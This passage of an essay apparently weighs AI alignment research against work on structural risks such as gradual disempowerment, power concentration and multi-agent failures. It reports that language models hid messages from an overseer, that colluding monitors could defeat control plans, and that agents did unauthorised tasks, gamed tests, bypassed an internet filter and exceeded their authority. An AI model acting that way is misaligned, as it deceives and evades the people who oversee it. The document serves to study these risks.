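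Carlsmith multiplies a chain of probabilities to reach his total of about 5 per cent, so halving any one of them would halve the total to 2.6. Research could do this by halving the 40 per cent chance that aligned systems are much harder to build, and a treaty could do it by halving the chance that misaligned systems are widely used. There are therefore several ways to reduce the risk, and the easiest need not be technical.

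One critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that work on slow societal change would prevent less harm than work to ensure that developers can prevent egregious lying by their systems, that AI systems do not get strong rights before they are fully aligned, and that no global war breaks out. The critic thought that failure to meet any of these conditions would be catastrophic in a much broader range of scenarios than the paper describes, and put the chance of scheming by AI that can replace humans at perhaps 20 per cent. The argument supports alignment research, but the other two conditions are matters for law and diplomacy. The commenter who put structural dangers at 40 per cent replied that competition could also undermine the first condition, if companies gave up honest systems for better performance or cut the budget for monitoring.

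Some alignment work would reduce more than one danger. 80,000 Hours considers alignment audits, which look for hidden goals in a system, a promising way to stop people from training AI to serve them secretly. An independent audit of Apex's advisers might find their loyalty to the company. It would do less against a military system openly designed to obey only the president. Audits help most where power depends on deception. Preventing the other cases requires rules about whom such systems may serve.

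People in the field have started to favour more work on power concentration. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, 43 of 59 respondents wanted more effort on takeover by humans with the help of AI. On a scale from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more), human takeover scored +0.78 and misaligned takeover scored −0.14. In a separate poll of only 16 people at the same summit, AI-enabled concentration of power ranked above misaligned AI as an area for a capable person to work in. These answers are about where additional effort should go, so they are compatible with believing that misaligned takeover causes more expected harm.

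The survey results are also weak evidence about what the whole field thinks. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, and had given them influential memos arguing for work on human takeover. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading the memos. The critic also suspected that some respondents wanted more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and so had to vote for less of something. Respondents who expected AI able to do more than 90 per cent of today's jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

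## The argument that structural risks are harder to work on and can wait

Someone who thinks structural risks are as bad as AI takeover could still want the next researcher to work on alignment, if a year's work achieves more there. Defenders argue that it does, both because researchers can do little about structural risks now and because they will do the same work better later, when the problems are visible and AI can help. These reasons apply to some structural work but not all of it. Designing a tax system for an economy without wages is hard today and may well become easier, but recording how often people follow a chatbot's advice is easy today, and today's data can't be collected later.

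### What waiting gains and what it risks

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that work on gradual disempowerment can wait. By the time people can see an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup coming, it may be too late to stop it, and the AI systems or humans behind it will push hard against any resistance. He expects gradual disempowerment, by contrast, to unfold slowly enough for people to study it as it happens. He thinks they could respond much better then than now, with help from powerful AI unless it is severely misaligned. He adds that if everyone were about to lose all power, everyone would have an extremely strong reason to prevent it.

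A simple model shows what this argument needs. Let *g* be how many times more a year's work achieves if people wait, and let *q* be the chance that they can still solve the problem by then. Waiting is better if:

*q* × *g* > 1

Suppose that waiting makes the work five times as productive. It then pays if the chance of still being able to respond is above 20 per cent. Davidson's contrast amounts to saying that *q* is close to zero for takeover and close to one for slow disempowerment. (The fivefold gain is invented.)

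Better tools alone can't justify doing alignment first, because they would speed up alignment research too. If AI makes both kinds of work five times as productive, the only remaining reason for that order is that alignment's deadline comes sooner. Much of the argument therefore depends on *q*, and critics of postponement dispute that it stays high.

A slow harm leaves time to act only if people keep the means to act while it unfolds. If a country automates its tax office, its police and most of its newsrooms over fifteen years, people who dislike the trend can strike at the start, officials can refuse to cooperate and reporters can investigate. By the end, everyone may understand the problem much better, but most of these ways of responding will be gone.

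One critic of Davidson's notes complained that he had examined the economy, culture and the state separately, although losses in one can cause losses in the others. The critic worried most that the idea of handing AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible, would win. Davidson answered that all three start in a good state, and he didn't see why they wouldn't keep each other that way. But he accepted that ordinary economic competition could spread ideas in favour of handing power to AI, even if people kept their wealth. If this feedback is strong and could still go either way, a small effort now could matter more than a large one in twenty years, but if Davidson is right about its direction, the effort is unnecessary.

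The same critic thought that gradual disempowerment had already begun, and cited the race between AI developers. If that is right, Davidson's advice to wait would not apply, because it covers only preparing in advance. He agreed that people should work on the problem while it is happening. But the race is weak evidence that humans are already losing control to AI, since humans are competing and human executives gain from it.

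People may also have the least incentive to respond in the cases that critics find most likely. One participant in the discussion distinguished a future in which everyone dies from one that is merely much worse than it could have been, and thought AI advisers were more likely to give too little warning of the second. People would then have less reason to hurry, and slow responses let early choices become hard to change. Forethought's examples of court precedents and treaties suggest that institutions can set rules for AI long before anyone sees the harm those rules allow.

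### Whether there is useful work to do now

In 2021 Critch recommended several existing fields to researchers who worry about extinction. They included multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment, and computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. He also listed fairness and transparency.

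Shulman, who would leave such research to aligned systems, doubted that work on multi-agent reinforcement learning would help much. Christiano was sceptical of most of the particular kinds of work Critch recommended, and thought it would generally be more valuable to help existing people and institutions coordinate. Critch replied that technical work could also help them coordinate. His example was the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically, so that the parties don't have to trust each other. He thought more inventions of this type were worth looking for, though he did not claim that blockchains would save the world.

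Shulman's doubt seems reasonable when applied to theories of how superhuman systems will bargain, since nobody can test those theories yet. It applies less to the groups of AI agents that companies already use, because those agents will interact for years before anyone trusts AI to do the research unaided. And if the most important coordination problems come earlier, between the humans developing AI, as Shulman believes, then aligned systems can't do the work in time.

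Duvenaud partly agreed with the defenders when a reader asked how to divide effort between gradual disempowerment and the risk of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to betray people. He said that work on the treacherous turn was still under-funded in absolute terms, and that gradual disempowerment was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". He also gave two reasons why the division might matter less. The two topics may need different skills, so someone good at one might not be available for the other. Gradual disempowerment may also be an extension of the alignment problem, one that AI systems aligned with a person or organisation would naturally start working on for them.

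The topic is also hard to work on because the danger is vaguer than, for example, deception, which a researcher can study by building a test that tempts a model to lie. A commenter on Davidson's notes reported that someone had called gradual disempowerment "indefinite pessimism", because it gives a broad reason to expect trouble without specifying what form it will take. Another participant compared this to playing a chess master, who will beat you although you can't predict the moves. The comparison is a fair defence of the forecast, but the forecast is still hard to use because it doesn't identify anything specific to prevent.

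Some of this vagueness may exist because few people have worked on the topic, in which case waiting for the field to be ready would prolong it. Alignment researchers can test for deception and flattery because other researchers spent years building the benchmarks. In 2021, Critch expected existential risk researchers to keep neglecting the field he was recommending for at least three to five years, largely because of scepticism like Christiano's. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) still described the risks from interacting AI systems as "systematically underappreciated and understudied", partly because groups of advanced agents were still rare and partly because single agents already posed so many unsolved problems.

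### Could anyone have stopped fake news in 1990?

The reader who asked Duvenaud about dividing effort also compared the AI safety community to an imagined tiny group in 1990 that foresaw the fake news and democratic backsliding of about 2020. He gave the group a mediocre reputation and $0.1 billion a year, which is what he thought the community had. He asked how likely the group was to use its early start to fix problems that people in 2020 could see but could not fix. He expected gradual disempowerment to look similar, with millions of people watching it happen and failing to persuade society to act. He said his intuition was fuzzy and the argument might be wrong. Duvenaud's answer did not address the analogy directly.

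The group would have had about $3 billion to spend over thirty years, but it would have struggled to know what to spend it on. In 1990 there were no smartphones or social media, and most people had never used the internet. A group that expected a lot of false news would probably have prepared for it on television and in newspapers. To prepare well for a harm, a group has to foresee how it will come about as well as the harm itself.

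On the other hand, some important decisions were still open. In 1996 the United States passed Section 230, a law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Hardly any large companies depended on it then, but by 2020 some of the world's largest did. A few well-prepared lawyers might have persuaded Congress to attach conditions to this protection. People disagree about whether any condition would have reduced fake news without harming free speech, but the lawyers would have faced much weaker opposition than their successors did.

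The analogy also doesn't explain why people failed in 2020. The problem may have been impossible to solve at any date, or it may have become much harder because the platforms had billions of users and plenty of money to defend their business. The analogy supports postponement only if the problem was never solvable. Even then it supports giving up more than waiting, because people in 2020 could see the problem and still failed to solve it.

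The analogy does point to one advantage of alignment research, that fewer people have to be persuaded. A small team can invent a training method, and a handful of companies can adopt it without the public having to understand it. Changing how a society gets its news means persuading millions. But some structural work can also be done by a few people, such as drafting a liability rule or agreeing on a standard for how AI agents identify themselves to each other. And a group that warned of AI takeover in 1990 would have had much the same reputation as one that warned of fake news, so public scepticism is no reason to prefer one topic to the other.

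### What research on groups of AI agents has produced

Past work makes it easier to judge how much researchers can do now. Hammond and colleagues, a group of 44 that includes Kulveit, sort the failures of AI groups by the agents' goals. Agents that share a goal may fail to coordinate. Agents with different goals may end up in conflict, which here means any outcome that leaves everyone worse off than necessary. Agents that are supposed to compete may collude.

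Hammond and colleagues ran an experiment on coordination. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A second model described a road scene to both, and each chose what to do. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained copies failed in 31. This is unsurprising, because the training gave the two drivers contradictory habits and they could not talk to each other. Agents with the same goal have no reason to lie, so a simple remedy is for one to announce what it will do and the others to follow. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, so the advice to wait looks sound for failures like these.

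They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' incentives cause the problem and more capable agents may make it worse. They argue that general progress in AI may not solve bargaining failures by default, because smarter agents still have reasons to hide what they know and demand too much. They compare AI systems that settle human disputes to adults who can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves.

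Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a test of 15 language models in which groups of agents fished from a shared lake, grazed animals on common land or ran polluting factories. The groups did best when everyone held back, but even with the most advanced models, the shared resource survived in only 54 per cent of cases. They also describe a study in which AI agents controlled eight simulated nations. All five models tested escalated in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available.

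The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. The shortage of remedies matters more. Researchers have taught simple agents to reward or punish one another into cooperating, but at the time of the report nobody had really transferred these methods to language models or to practical use. In the military case, keeping humans in charge is a remedy that does not depend on better AI. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would require this for decisions about nuclear weapons.

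The evidence on collusion includes a real case from Germany, where petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. The algorithms adjusted prices using past sales prices, the weather and information about competitors. According to the study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two stations and by 9 per cent in all markets with more than one. The algorithms had apparently learned that undercutting each other was unprofitable. Existing law may not cover this, because it is hard to show that an algorithm intended to collude.

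In tests on simple markets, larger minimum steps between prices and changes to how pricing algorithms learn made collusion harder. On financial markets, better detectors have forced manipulative trading agents to disguise their orders so much that the manipulation works less well. These remedies are limited, but regulators could try some of them now. A competition authority that waited until algorithms set most prices would face more companies with an interest in keeping the algorithms.

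Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text. In one experiment, a model had to get a secret past an equally capable overseer to a partner who could decode it. GPT-2 could not do this, but GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 per cent of the time and GPT-4 26 per cent, although neither had special training for it. Rewording every message without changing its meaning might destroy such signals, though researchers have found that watermarks, a similar kind of hidden signal, survive rewording surprisingly well.

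This result matters for single-system alignment because many plans for making one powerful system safe use other AI systems to monitor it, argue against it or search for its weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues point out that these plans rely on the systems not colluding. If the monitored system and its monitor can exchange hidden messages, the plan may fail even though each passed its own tests. Developers who want to rely on such plans can't leave collusion research to already aligned systems, because they need that research to align those systems.

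### Measuring disempowerment in conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) appeared about a year after *Gradual Disempowerment* and shares two authors with it. It measures something narrower than the loss of influence the earlier paper describes, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

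A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for their *potential* to cause each kind of distortion. It also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message. User ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

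| Kind of distortion | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Users' ratings when there were such signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against him | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average |
| Value judgements | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and tells the user to leave | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found | Below average |
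| Actions | Claude writes a break-up message and the user sends it unchanged | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% | Below average |

These shares are small, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

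Sharma and colleagues say their method is good for finding broad patterns but not for precise estimates. The rating model came within one level of human raters in over 95 per cent of cases, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The study covers one company's product, Claude, and Claude also did the rating. The researchers couldn't see what users did after they closed the conversation, so real harm is probably more common than the signs of it.

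These figures do not measure gradual disempowerment directly, because someone whom a chatbot has misled about her partner has not lost any say over the economy or the state. But Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection. People will probably compete with other people who use AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those users work faster but produce things that fit their own values less well, important work could drift away from what anybody wants while people are still doing it.

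The ratings bear on Davidson's claim that people can watch a slow harm and respond to it. Users who showed signs of regret about their actions gave lower ratings, so they had noticed that something was wrong. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave higher ratings than average, and most of them kept those beliefs. Society can't rely on the people affected by that kind of harm to complain. Researchers outside the conversation did detect it, which supports Davidson, but only because they had built tools to look for it.

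Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to reconstruct the trend from conversations that users had rated. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started to leave ratings. The records that might have answered this question no longer exist, so waiting will not help. Other companies could avoid the same gap by starting to measure now, using the prompts and rating scales that Sharma and colleagues have published.

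Sharma and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training corrects the problem. Developers often train an assistant with a *preference model*, which predicts which of several replies people would prefer. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into distorting replies, collected 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and let a standard preference model choose among them. Its choices were about as good as the average reply, and it sometimes picked a distorting reply when a harmless one was available.

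Training a preference model to choose the harmless replies could be a remedy, and it needs no new science. That is ordinary alignment work on a single system, so the two research programmes overlap here. The obstacle is commercial. Conversations with the potential for distortion got better ratings than average in all three categories, so a company that trained this potential away might lose users to a competitor that did not.

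## The argument that others already cover structural risks

Even if useful work on structural risks is possible today, other people may already be doing it. Economists, political scientists, lawyers and arms control specialists have studied inequality, competition and war for generations, while few people know how to do alignment research. A defender can conclude that a newcomer would add little to those crowded fields and much more to alignment research.

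### How neglectedness works

A problem is *neglected* if few people work on it compared with its importance. The first researchers on a problem usually find the easiest results, so each additional one tends to add less. A common simplification is that progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers. If *N* people work on a problem and *S* measures how much progress on it is worth, one more person adds about:

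*S* / *N*

Suppose progress on alignment is worth three times as much as progress on structural risks, and that 300 people work on alignment and 50 safety researchers on structural risks. One more person adds 3/300 = 0.01 in alignment and 1/50 = 0.02 in structural work, so she should choose structural work. But perhaps 10,000 scholars in other fields also study inequality, competition and war. If their work is on average 5 per cent as relevant as a specialist's, they count as 500 more specialists. One more person on structural risks then adds 1/550, or about 0.002, and alignment is more than five times as good a choice. The ranking changes once the outsiders' work is half of 1 per cent as relevant. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

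Both sides argue from how many people already work on structural risks, but they count different people. Critch counted researchers who worry about extinction and found nearly all of them working on alignment. Hammond and colleagues likewise judge that the vast majority of AI safety research has concerned a single AI system, often with a single human implicitly in mind. Defenders count everyone whose work bears on structural risks, including people outside AI safety. Both counts can be accurate, so the dispute is about how much the work of those outsiders helps.

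### Who makes the argument

In the main exchanges, defenders more often assume than argue that other fields cover structural risks. Christiano, for example, doubted the value of the research Critch recommended, rather than arguing that enough people were already doing it. Critch accepted part of the defenders' premise, since he thought people who study multi-agent systems already think implicitly about the processes he described. But he wanted researchers who worry about extinction to join them, because he thought the work was neglected as a way to prevent extinction.

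Google DeepMind's published plan for preventing severe harm from AGI leaves structural risks aside. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) divide the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrate on the first two. They define structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. Allan Dafoe, who helped propose the structural category in 2019, is a co-author.

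Shah and colleagues put structural risks out of scope because each risk often needs its own approach, and because an AI developer is poorly placed to address risks that often require new norms or institutions. Neither reason is that other disciplines have these risks under control. They do make that kind of argument about mistakes, in which a system causes harm without knowing it. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well for AI mistakes as it has for human ones.

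These are good reasons for a company's safety team to leave structural risks to others, since a company can't write a treaty. They are weaker reasons for a researcher who has not yet chosen an employer and could join a university or a ministry. Shah and colleagues call technical solutions only half of the picture and want wider agreement on standards so that competition does not start a race to the bottom on safety. They add that much of their technical work will help with structural risks too. For example, if developers can train a model towards any chosen target, regulators can require models to meet loosely worded specifications.

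### What other fields have studied

Economists have done the most work on these risks. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews models in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse on the way to AGI. It also covers a study of work when machines can do most production tasks, and analyses of the trade-off between growth and existential risk. It concludes that predictions of output after AGI are "radically assumption-sensitive". *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) cites work on income under nearly full automation and on who will own the AI, as well as a University of Chicago Press volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

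AI's effect on workers depends largely on whether it replaces them or makes them more productive, as *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) shows with a production formula that allows for both. Suppose AI workers can do everything people do and increase the workforce a hundredfold. In a standard model in which capital earns a third of all income, wages fall to about 22 per cent of their old level if the stock of machines and buildings stays the same (100^(−1/3) ≈ 0.22). If that stock also grows a hundredfold, wages don't change, but human workers' share of income still falls from two-thirds to two-thirds of 1 per cent. Critics of the focus on alignment would worry more about the share than the wage, because workers who produce so little of the total have little power to win concessions by striking.

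*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) goes further and assumes that AGI replaces all human tasks. It reduces the weight of human labour in the production formula to zero, so wages also fall to zero and economic power shifts entirely to the owners of capital. The paper predicts a collapse in demand unless income is distributed in another way, such as through a universal basic income or a tax on AI. The zero wage follows directly from the assumption, and the remedies need a state that still wants to support people whose work it no longer needs. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) treats AGI as both a worker and an asset that manages resources by itself, and asks whether full economic autonomy for AGI would bring plenty for everyone or strengthen a class system based on ownership of the technology.

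Economists have also begun to model misalignment. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies firms whose AI agents have goals besides the firm's profit. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks. The firms in his model still need human workers.

Some people still think economists are doing too little. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has argued that economists would think more seriously about AGI if they thought it was as close as AI scientists do. The paper calls on economists and AI researchers to "begin" work on post-AGI economics, but "begin" understates what economists have done on wages and growth.

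Research on states that no longer need their citizens' labour can more fairly be called neglected. Political scientists have studied rentier states, which can do without their citizens' taxes, but oil states still need people as soldiers, police and officials. The most prominent accounts in this debate of a state that needs none of them are *Gradual Disempowerment* and the 80,000 Hours article on power concentration, both from the safety field. A newcomer could therefore add a lot, especially one who knows political science.

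An established field in security studies covers conflict between AI-assisted powers, but much of its work assumes that people still do most of the fighting and deciding. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* predicted that armed forces would use AI mostly in orderly settings, and the War Room article was about officers who work alongside it. Both are relevant to the next decade, but neither analyses Herd's scenario, in which many owners have AGIs that can build secret factories and improve themselves.

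| Work | Subject | Does it assume AI that can do nearly all human work? |
|---|---|---|
| *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* | Wages and wealth | Yes |
| *The Future of Work and Capital* | Wages and productivity | In some cases |
| *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* | Ownership and economic rights | Considers it |
| Pinter | Misaligned AI agents in firms | No |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Economy, culture and state | Yes, eventually |
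| *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* | Military use of AI | No |
| The War Room article | Military decisions | No |

Research on groups of AI agents builds on older work in other fields. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) draws on decades of game theory and economics, but concludes that making groups of language models safe will take deliberate effort. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) covers the literature on single agents only briefly because it considers their safety problems "well documented". It concentrates on harms that spread through populations of agents, such as polarisation and cascades.

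AI researchers who move into structural risks may lack the training for that work. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) borrows ideas from sociology, social psychology and organisational studies but disclaims expertise in those fields. This gives defenders a better argument than the number of economists already working on structural risks. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning has a rare skill that alignment needs, and might be a mediocre political scientist. The reverse applies to an economist or lawyer who wants to reduce the risk. Neither should choose what to work on solely by how many people already work on each problem.

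### Whether companies will solve alignment for profit

Critch's advice that the next researcher should study bargaining is itself an argument from neglectedness. Technology companies worth trillions of dollars have a reason to fund alignment research, but hardly anyone has a similar reason to fund bargaining research.

Christiano replied that in Critch's own story, the production web, such companies try to make their systems do what they want and fail. He couldn't see how Critch reconciled this with the view that commercial incentives would solve single-system alignment. Perhaps, he suggested, Critch meant that the companies would try so hard that extra researchers would make little difference. Christiano gave four reasons to doubt that:

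- Few people work on these problems yet, so a few more make a large proportional difference.
- If huge investment is coming, early research and training will be worth more, because it is hard to expand a field quickly.
- AI may improve so fast that nobody can solve the problems just in time without preparation.
- Customers will often be content with misaligned systems that seem to do a good job, so companies may stop improving alignment before it is safe.

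The second and third reasons apply equally to research on bargaining. The fourth is specific to alignment. It is the strongest answer to Critch because it explains why a company could try hard, sell its product and still leave the dangerous part unsolved.

Critch answered that "another Paul" would do more good by working on interactions between many AI systems and owners, because these interactions will strongly affect what owners want their AI to do.

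Pinter's model shows how far commercial incentives might go. Each firm gives an AI agent some computing capacity, which the agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without writing the software the firm wanted. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the test. The owner knows the agent's preferences but cannot control how it uses the capacity.

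Price changes discourage the agents from cutting back their useful work. When they do less of it, firms need fewer human workers, and wages fall. Each remaining hour of useful AI work then earns more profit, which also makes it more attractive to the agents. Suppose, for example, that 1 per cent more human labour raises output by 0.6 per cent, and 1 per cent more useful AI work raises it by 0.3 per cent. If the agents halve their useful work, the profit from a little more of it rises by about 19 per cent at the old wage, but by about 62 per cent once the wage has fallen. If AI had replaced the workers, there would be no wage to fall, so this restraint would disappear.

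The restraint weakens if the agents' misconduct also raises the chance of a disaster that hits all firms. In Pinter's model, a disaster reduces profits but does not change the agent's test score. If the chance of a disaster that destroys half of output rises from 1 to 20 per cent, the agent finds useful work about a tenth less attractive and neglects it more. The economy can settle into a state with little misconduct or one with a lot. Firms do not take into account how their AI adds to the shared danger, so they can install too much of it. In a version with two industries, they can also install too little in one.

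Pinter also finds that checking AI agents more closely doesn't necessarily make people better off if every firm does it. More useful AI work raises wages, which makes that work less profitable and partly undoes the gain. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can help. In this model, the incentives that Critch relied on exist but fall short of what society needs, and closing the gap takes coordination. The model is limited as evidence. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, their central answers implied little misconduct for now, but these are language models' guesses about a simplified economy.

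### What companies did in 2026

What AI companies did in 2026 supports part of each man's argument. In July, OpenAI's agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Pinter cites the attack as an example of AI agents imposing costs on other firms. OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

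In September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

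Critch was right that companies have strong reasons to care about such failures, since OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch. Christiano was right that a company can care and still fail. The episodes are weaker evidence about where the next researcher should work. They show that alignment is unsolved, but also that companies will now put more of their own people on agents that exceed their authority. OpenAI paused over failures it could see, so its pauses don't show how companies treat a system that satisfies its users while working against their interests.

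Anthropic's conduct shows how competition can weaken these incentives. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). However, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

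A company may thus accept a few weeks' delay to fix a particular fault but refuse an open-ended delay that lets a rival get ahead. Better alignment methods would make that choice easier because safeguards would be ready sooner. An agreement that binds rivals too would help, but the accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). This evidence supports Critch's case for work on bargaining more than his confidence that companies will solve alignment without help.

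### Whether fixing visible problems speeds deployment

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, gave another reason to avoid problems that companies already care about in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). He calls some safety problems "legible", meaning that company leaders and policymakers understand them and are unlikely to allow an AI to be deployed while these problems seem unsolved. His examples include models that help with terrorism or say they want to cause human extinction. He calls other problems "illegible", meaning that leaders overlook them or find them hard to understand, and may deploy AI without solving them.

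If leaders delay deployment only until the problems they can see are solved, solving those problems sooner brings deployment forward. Suppose the visible problems will take three years to solve and an obscure one will take five. Leaders will deploy after three years, before the obscure problem is solved. If more researchers solve the visible problems in two years, leaders will deploy a year earlier, leaving less time for the obscure one. If somebody instead persuades leaders that the obscure problem is real, they will wait five years. Dai therefore thought that work on legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. He also expected illegible problems to be neglected, because researchers and funders tend to overlook the same problems as leaders.

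Dai's own list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the risk that AI systems coordinate so well that economies of scale concentrate resources and power, and the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking precautions against extinction. His argument therefore supports some structural work. One participant in the discussion also warned that campaigners who base the case for caution on AI takeover would lose that case if somebody made a breakthrough in alignment, even though other dangers would remain.

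Several readers doubted that leaders delay deployment even for visible problems. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to deploy a system even if it had a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic safety problems. Dai replied that his argument would then apply to whichever problems do hold up deployment. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that some problems do. On Dai's reasoning, teaching that model to stay within its authority would have brought its release forward. Whether an earlier release would have been bad depends on what else is wrong with the model.

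Dai suggested a reply on Christiano's behalf, that researchers may need to solve a visible problem before they can approach an obscure one. Work on aligning today's models, for example, may build the skills for aligning systems that people can't supervise directly. Dai would then ask whether some even more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

Another reader objected by citing Joseph Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. The reader argued that if Carlsmith did not help write the document describing how Anthropic's model should behave, Anthropic would release the model at the same time with a worse document. The reader also thought a problem is often easiest to solve just after it becomes visible, because researchers can then run experiments on it. The objection is strong where the company would release the model anyway, but weaker for failures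 serious enough to stop a release.

Some participants disagreed about which problems are legible. One suggested that many technical researchers accept Dai's reasoning but think executives still don't understand the technical problems. Another wrote that gradual disempowerment is obvious to some people in the field, while others consider it a non-issue once alignment is solved. A third suspected that many neglected problems have been "neglected for good reason", and worried that Dai would draw scarce talent away from urgent work. Dai's argument therefore can't settle whether to work on alignment or structural risks. It applies to individual projects, and a researcher has to ask whether success on each one would remove the last obstacle to a release.
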